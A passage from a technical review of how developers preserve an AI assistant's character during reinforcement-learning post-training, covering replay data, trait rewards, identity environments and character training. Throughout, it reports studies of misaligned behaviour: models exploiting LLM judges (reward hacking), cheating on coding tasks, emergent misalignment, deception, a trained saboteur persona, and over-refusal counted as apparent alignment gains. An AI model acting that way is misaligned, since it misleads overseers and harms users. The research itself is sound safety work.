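at each position. Here e_v is the model's internal vector for token v, d is the length of that vector, and each average covers one model's predictions for the next token. The weight w is largest where the reference model is undecided between a few plausible tokens.

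This distance partly addresses a weakness of KL divergence, which treats "Sure" and "Certainly" as unrelated. Words with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors, so swapping one for another adds a smaller penalty. But words with opposite meanings can also have similar vectors, so changing "yes" to "no" in a medical answer might not add a large penalty.

With Content-Free Anchoring, the largest loss on any test outside the subject ranged from 0.1% to 9.1% across three subjects and three model sizes. With an ordinary KL penalty on the RL prompts, it reached 36% in one case. Content-Free Anchoring also added only about 11% to the time per step, compared with 37% for the KL penalty, because the reference model can be unloaded from GPU memory after its single pass.

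With 320 sequences, real images and questions gave better protection than random text, but random text matched them at 640 and gave better protection at higher numbers. On six further tests, the real examples preserved text recognition, which they covered, but their largest loss on the other tests was 29.9%, compared with 7.4% for random text. Most configurations had only one run, although three seeds for one model and subject supported the same conclusions.

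This is probably because a change to shared parameters affects the model's outputs on many inputs, including meaningless ones. But Kumar and colleagues prove that abilities closely related to the RL task need anchors with relevant content. An assistant's way of explaining mathematics may well be one of these abilities, since RL directly trains the responses in which it appears.

A developer can also choose inputs for the behavior they might reveal. *SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) selects SFT examples that change the model little on a set of reference prompts. It measures drift as KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), averaged over those prompts, and uses Pinsker's inequality to limit how much the probability of any chosen set of bad replies can rise. To guarantee a rise of no more than one percentage point, a developer would have to keep the KL below 0.0002 nats, which is very strict for long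 replies.

### Repair after training

Replay during RL would matter less if developers could easily restore a damaged persona afterward. In the OpenAI paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested this on GPT-4o. They made the model broadly misaligned by fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then fine-tuned it again on harmless data.

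Thirty-five steps of training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, all from a single ambiguous reply. Training on correct health advice, an unrelated subject, reduced them to 0.5% in the same number of steps. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misaligned behavior became less common, though some did not fully return to their original levels within 180 steps.

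The model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Unrelated good examples seem to restore the model's general character more readily than they remove a specific bad habit. This fits the persona account, in which the well-behaved assistant remains available after narrow training and a little evidence is enough to select it again.

Wang and colleagues caution that their result covers only this kind of misalignment. The misalignment came from a short supervised run, and thousands of RL steps might change a model in ways that are harder to reverse. Kaczér and colleagues' interleaved examples are closer to replay, because they were mixed into the harmful training, but that experiment also used supervised training.

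Mixing good data into training also has a limit. Wang and colleagues varied the share of subtly wrong health advice in a fixed set of 6,000 examples and found that 25% was enough to produce mild misalignment, even with the rest correct. At 5%, the misalignment score was still zero, but an internal feature associated with toxic characters had become more active. A replay set could therefore keep a model's answers looking normal while its internal state begins to change.

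### The persona in the replayed text

Developers chose most of these replay sets to protect skills, so the sets contain little of an assistant's character. InstructGPT replayed pretraining text, which includes the voices of many people and fictional characters. Replaying it helps preserve reading comprehension and translation, but doesn't favor the assistant's character over any other. That character had to come from the supervised examples, the reward model and the KL penalty toward the SFT model.

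DeepSeek's supervised set had more relevant material, including creative writing, role-play and "self-cognition" (questions about the model itself). General examples made up 22% of the set but only about 6% of its tokens, because their responses were much shorter than the worked solutions. Almost all the examples were single exchanges, whereas Anthropic describes models drifting from the Assistant over long conversations.

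DeepSeek trained R1 to reason in a conversational style. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's solutions in that style, and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote many more to match. As a result, R1 uses "I" more often, whereas R1-Zero tended to use "we" or no pronoun. DeepSeek chose the style because users find it engaging, but warns that it may also lead them to trust the model more than they should. Because an engaging style is not evidence of good character, replaying these solutions during RL would preserve only the style.

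The replay buffer in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* stores the policy's own correct responses. If the policy starts mixing languages halfway through a run, its later correct responses will mix them too, and replaying them will reinforce the habit. The buffer also keeps growing, so if each pass through the data adds the same number of correct responses to a problem, the first pass accounts for only a tenth of them after ten passes. A developer who wants to keep the original assistant's voice could store the first pass's responses separately and keep replaying them at a fixed rate, but this would protect only the way the assistant talks about mathematics.

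## Putting character data into the RL mixture

Replayed text shows a model how its persona should behave, but the RL reward still doesn't depend on persona. Developers can change this by adding character-testing prompts to the RL mixture and having a judge, usually another language model, score the responses. In the math problem with four possible responses, a KL penalty could only preserve the ratio between the two voices, because both received the same reward. A judge that scored the voice would give one of them a higher reward.

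### From one prompt to an update

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI tried this. In one example conversation, a user is writing a blog post about curcumin, a compound in turmeric, as a treatment for Crohn's disease. The assistant had earlier cited a 2020 clinical trial with impressive results. The user can't find the trial and asks whether it is real and which claims are defensible.

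The conversation comes with four criteria for the judge. The response should clearly retract the claim, avoid invented citations, separate the evidence on Crohn's from that on ulcerative colitis, and make only claims the user can check. Suppose the policy samples four responses and the judge gives a quarter of a point for each criterion met. GRPO's formula then gives these advantages.

| Response | Reward | Advantage |
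|---|---|---|
| Retracts the claim and gives only checkable evidence | 1.00 | +1.34 |
| Retracts the claim but confuses the two diseases | 0.75 | +0.45 |
| Drops the trial without admitting the error and confuses the diseases | 0.50 | −0.45 |
| Insists that the trial is real but separates the diseases | 0.25 | −1.34 |

The update makes every token of the first two responses more likely and every token of the other two less likely. It reinforces incidental tone and phrasing along with the honest retraction, so any habit common among high-scoring responses also becomes more frequent.

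Scoring responses only against each other can also reinforce bad ones. If no response retracts the claim and the rewards are 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0, the first two still get an advantage of +1. *CRPO* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies this problem in role-playing models. When every response in a group drifts out of character, GRPO still reinforces the best of them, and the model gradually learns a generic style.

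Their remedy scores task and style separately and compares each style score with a running average of the same character's past scores. If that average is 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, a style score of 0.25 gets an advantage of −1.75, even if the rest of the group scored lower. They also have the model write one response per group without any character instructions, as an example of the style to avoid. With models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, this kept characters more consistent than GRPO and other standard RL methods did.

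### Fifteen traits in 5% of the data

Even with a good judge, most of the mixture is still problems whose reward doesn't depend on character. The method works as an anchor only if rewarding character on a few prompts changes behavior on the others.

Jagadeesh and colleagues chose fifteen traits based on recurring concerns in alignment research. They include truthfulness, corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown), planning for what could go wrong, protecting the weaker party in a dispute, and applying the same standards whoever benefits. Others are closer to work habits, such as packing useful content into a short answer. A language model wrote each conversation from a description of one trait and one of twelve domains, including health, law, engineering and creative writing. It was told to create realistic situations with conflicting interests or uncertain facts, where neither a refusal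 nor ordinary helpfulness would be enough.

These conversations made up 5% of the RL data, and the rest was OpenAI's standard mixture. A baseline started from the same model and used the same amount of computation but trained only on the standard mixture. On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 and the baseline scored 0.406. Three further runs changed only the contents of the 5%.

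| Content of the 5% | What the judge rewarded | Result compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve domains | beneficial traits | better on 44 of 53 other evaluations |
| All domains except health and science | beneficial traits | better on health and mental-health evaluations |
| Health only | beneficial behavior | better on 17 of 19 non-health evaluations |
| All twelve domains | general helpfulness and instruction following | no significant gain on any of 10 evaluations |

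The 53 evaluations covered deception, cheating on programming tasks, medical advice and similar behavior. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the gains and 3 of the losses were statistically significant.

The health-only result is the most surprising, because medical conversations seem to have little to do with programming. The alignment score rose from 0.136 to 0.400 on coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. In OpenAI's summary of the paper, Jagadeesh and colleagues write that this finding partly inspired the study and compare it to emergent misalignment in reverse. The persona account predicts this kind of transfer, since rewarding honest medical advice should strengthen an honest character in general.

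In the last row of the table, the same prompts with an ordinary helpfulness reward produced no significant improvement. A developer who adds varied chat prompts to the mixture to protect a persona therefore also needs the judge to reward the character.

The paper's error bars reflect variation between test responses, not between training runs, so a lucky run could have inflated some results. But all three runs that rewarded beneficial behavior improved, while the run that rewarded general helpfulness did not, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

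### How much of the gain is character

Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. On the alignment tests, the trait-trained model refused or partly refused 23.9% of requests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday chat, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.

To check whether refusals explained the gains, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only cases where neither model refused. The trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110. However, seven of the 20 tested the trained traits. On the other thirteen, the average gain was only 0.061, and it was nearly zero on tests of scheming and of deception in written reasoning. For those two behaviors, the model may have learned mainly to decline risky tasks.

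Realistic tests also showed smaller gains. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real use of OpenAI's products. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of them, but by only 3.6 points on average, which implies an average gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The model may behave better when a prompt looks like a test. It may also have had less room to improve on ordinary requests.

The trait data did not reduce capability. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, was 76.2% with the trait data and 71.5% without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic software engineering, it was 30.5% with the data and 23.4% without. It is hard to explain why replacing programming and other standard data with conversations about character would raise a programming score by seven points, and the gain may partly reflect differences between runs. The results still show no sign of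 the trade-off that strong KL penalties produced in other experiments. Jagadeesh and colleagues did not directly compare trait rewards with a KL penalty.

### Resistance to later pressure

An anchor is more valuable if the persona also withstands attempts to change it. Jagadeesh and colleagues first tested this with prompts. Across five health and mental-health evaluations, an instruction to play a bad medical adviser lowered the baseline's score from 0.395 to 0.144, but lowered the trait-trained model's score only from 0.455 to 0.336. An instruction to give careful medical guidance raised both models' scores by about 0.09, so the trait-trained model still responded to persona prompts.

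They then fine-tuned models on inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. The table shows how far each alignment score fell.

| Evaluation | Model before RL | Model after trait RL |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | −0.27 | −0.16 |

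The trait-trained model learned much of the bad medical behavior, but the behavior spread to other subjects far less than in the comparison model. This is what a developer would want from an anchor. However, Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that the comparison model had received no RL, so ordinary RL might have given the same protection. They also tested only short supervised fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show whether the traits would survive thousands of further RL steps on mathematics after the character data was removed.

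### Beam's identity environment

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes character training in an open model with 501 billion parameters. The company trained one expert model for coding, mathematics and agent tasks and another for conversation and safety, then merged them. For the second expert, it listed two principles that no instruction may override: safety and "model identity", which means that Beam remains an AI assistant.

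The identity environment is a set of RL tasks that reward the model for keeping its default persona, a helpful assistant named Beam and made by Reflection. Some prompts are ordinary questions about what the model is, and others are attempts to talk it into a different identity. A judge model scores the replies because a keyword search for "ChatGPT" would flag the correct answer "I'm not ChatGPT" along with the wrong answer "I'm ChatGPT".

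Before RL, the developers seeded the behavior with a small set of supervised examples, 0.48% of the total. Half used Beam's standard system prompt and half used a generic one, so that the identity wouldn't depend on the prompt. The report's account of the environment includes no comparison run without it, so it doesn't show whether the environment improved on the supervised examples. Knowing its name and maker is also only a small part of a model's character, and a rude or dishonest model could still identify itself correctly.

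A formula elsewhere in the report helps explain the seeding. If q is the share of responses that show a behavior and L = ln(q/(1 − q)) is its log-odds, then during GRPO

dL/dt ≈ 2c · g · q(1 − q),

where c is a constant for the training recipe and g is the behavior's reward advantage over the alternatives, in standard deviations. A behavior in 1% of responses gains log-odds 25 times more slowly than one in 50%, even if the judge likes both equally. When Reflection AI fitted the constant on a single run and applied the same reasoning to rewards, its predictions across 318 runs had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains.

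If g is zero, the formula predicts that a behavior stays as common as it was after supervised training. But the formula leaves out effects that spread from other tasks, so a persona that the reward ignores may still change. Reflection's developers saw one such effect when some agent tasks required the model to ask the user for missing information. The model then began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversation, and they had to add a penalty to the conversation reward to stop it.

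The merging stage used no reward. As in GLM-5's final stage, training reduced the model's KL divergence from a teacher, and the conversation expert was the teacher for every identity prompt. This avoids two weaknesses of the usual KL penalty, because the teacher has already learned the persona and the prompts test it.

### When the reward grades only the answer

A mixture can include persona prompts without rewarding character. Oh and colleagues found that their ordinary RLVR run slightly weakened role-play. Their variant, PerMix-RLVR, differed only in adding a randomly chosen persona, such as a profession or a personality, to the system prompt of each mathematics problem. The reward still depended only on the answer. They tested the models with sixteen personas, including a mathematician, a kindergartener and a carpenter.

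| Training | Mean accuracy on MATH500 | Accuracy with the worst persona | Worst accuracy ÷ best | Staying in character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 28.6% | 0.62 | 3.19 |
| RLVR | 46.8% | 34.0% | 0.68 | 3.06 |
| PerMix-RLVR | 47.1% | 41.0% | 0.82 | 3.41 |

Ordinary RLVR made accuracy less sensitive to the persona, and PerMix-RLVR reduced that sensitivity much more. Ordinary RLVR also lowered scores for staying in character and for imitating a persona's way of speaking, although the average over all five role-play tests rose slightly, from 2.76 to 2.79. PerMix-RLVR reversed this loss in role-play. Its benefits were less consistent in programming, where its ratio of worst to best accuracy on medium-difficulty problems was lower than that of ordinary RLVR.

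Oh and colleagues explain these results by treating RLVR as a filter on style. Their formula matches the earlier update for a mix of personas, so at small β it reweights each style almost in proportion to its accuracy. Suppose a childlike style is right 20% of the time and an expert style 80%. Without a persona prompt, the childlike style might start at 1% of responses and fall to about 0.25%. With a prompt to play a kindergartener, it might start at 90% and fall to 69%.

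Ordinary RLVR applies this filter only to the model's default styles, so its effect on an unfamiliar persona at test time is unpredictable. Training with many personas extends the filter to the styles they require, which explains the improvement in worst-case accuracy. It explains the improvement in role-play less well, because a prompted character in the example still falls from 90% to 69%, whereas the PerMix model stayed in character better than the original. The paper reports no error bars for the role-play scores, so differences of 0.1 to 0.3 could partly be noise. This explanation also relies on style and reasoning being separate, a simplification Oh and colleagues acknowledge.

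PerMix-RLVR preserves a model's ability to play many characters on request. Training for this ability might weaken the default character if the model became too willing to adopt any persona a user proposed.

### Character trained before RL

Developers can instead train the character first and hope that it survives RL. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open method for doing this. For each of eleven personas, they wrote a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". A larger model wrote responses that followed the constitution, the model in training wrote ordinary ones, and DPO taught it to prefer the larger model's responses. The model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself. Supervised training on this text gave the character details that the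 constitution had not mentioned. The DPO stage included a KL penalty for stability, so a developer can install a new character even with a penalty that pulls the model toward the old assistant.

The personas held up well in chat. Maiya and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize them, then had the original assistant write the first reply in a conversation and the character-trained model write the second. The classifier scored 0.86 to 0.95 (1 is perfect) for the three models tested, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 without the self-written data. The personas also persisted better than ones created by a system prompt when the model was told to drop any role-play.

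The personas weakened considerably outside chat. An independent replication gave ten of them multi-step tasks with simulated tools, each ending in an email. The classifier scored 0.86 to 0.94 on ordinary chat replies but only 0.29 to 0.55 on the emails. Guessing would score about 0.09, so some character remained. The email format explained part of the drop, since a sarcastic assistant may sensibly write a plain business message. But most of the drop disappeared when the same models drafted emails without the tools and agent instructions.

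This is a serious limitation for reasoning models, because much of their RL is now on agent tasks. If the persona hardly appears in those tasks, RL can't reinforce it there, and a KL penalty toward the character-trained model would preserve the plain manner that model already has in them. Maiya and colleagues did no RL after character training, so their results don't show how much of a persona would survive it. Their models also had at most 8 billion parameters.

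Trait rewards during RL may transfer better to agent tasks. In Jagadeesh and colleagues' test of deceptive tool use, misbehavior fell from 91.3% to 67.8%, although the trait data didn't specifically train tool use. The rate was still high, and part of the improvement came from refusals.

### Judges that models can fool

Rewarding character brings back the risk of over-optimization. Liu and colleagues' case for dropping the KL penalty relied on having an exact answer checker, and a judge that scores honesty or warmth is not exact. A developer who sets β to zero for mathematics may therefore still want a KL penalty on the character prompts.

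Reflection's developers ran into this repeatedly. To teach Beam to admit uncertainty, they first gave the most reward for confident right answers, less for hedged ones, and the least for confident wrong ones. The judge inferred confidence from the wording, and the model learned to exploit that. They then switched to a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for declining to answer, and 0 for a wrong one. Answering now has a higher expected reward than declining only if the model is more likely than not to be right, and careful phrasing earns nothing extra.

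Their reward for conversational quality failed more severely. In the first version, the model's score on separate tests rose early, then collapsed as the model learned to exploit the judge. A stronger judge and better comparison responses helped, but progress still stalled until the developers fixed specific exploits. They also penalized length because the judge preferred long answers. Throughout, they collected new human ratings every two weeks, since only people could reliably tell whether the judge's preferences still matched their own. DeepSeek had limited R1's preference rewards to the last 400 steps to avoid similar exploitation, but an anchor that works for only a few hundred steps would not protect the persona for most of a long run.

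Judges can also make character training look better than it is. Maiya and colleagues used GLM 4.5 Air both to write the preferred responses and to judge the coherence of the results. They warn that this kind of evaluation may be circular and recommend human raters.

### Character that appears only in some settings

A model may also learn to show a trait only on prompts that resemble the graded ones. Reflection's developers describe a related problem, "split-braining", in which a model merged from two experts behaves like one on some prompts and like the other on the rest. To test for this, they hid difficult reasoning problems inside casual conversations. The model still solved the problems, but it sometimes ignored small requests, such as a change of output format, and needed stronger conversational cues before it behaved like the conversation expert. It evidently defaulted to habits from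 technical training whenever a prompt looked technical.

For a persona, this could mean an assistant that is considerate when a user asks for comfort but careless when the same user asks it to clean up a database. Varying the domain of the character prompts, as OpenAI did, should reduce this risk. Including agent tasks would address it more directly, but judging character over a long series of commands is harder than judging one reply.

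### Choosing the character

Developers can use a KL penalty without describing the character they want to keep, but character rewards require someone to write that description. Maiya and colleagues used the same procedure to train a loving assistant and a saboteur that hides harmful advice behind apparent helpfulness, so the method doesn't protect against a badly chosen character.

Even well-meant traits can be contentious. OpenAI's list includes "anti-hierarchy governance", which favors open criteria and shared decision-making over prestige and dominance. Many users would welcome this, but others work in organizations that rely on a clear chain of command. Jagadeesh and colleagues present the list as a starting point for research and write that choosing values for advanced AI needs democratic input.

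They also warn against locking in an undesirable persona. If trait rewards make a character harder to dislodge, they could also make a mistaken trait harder to correct. Corrigibility is meant to keep correction possible, but even after training it was one of the model's weakest traits, at 0.468.
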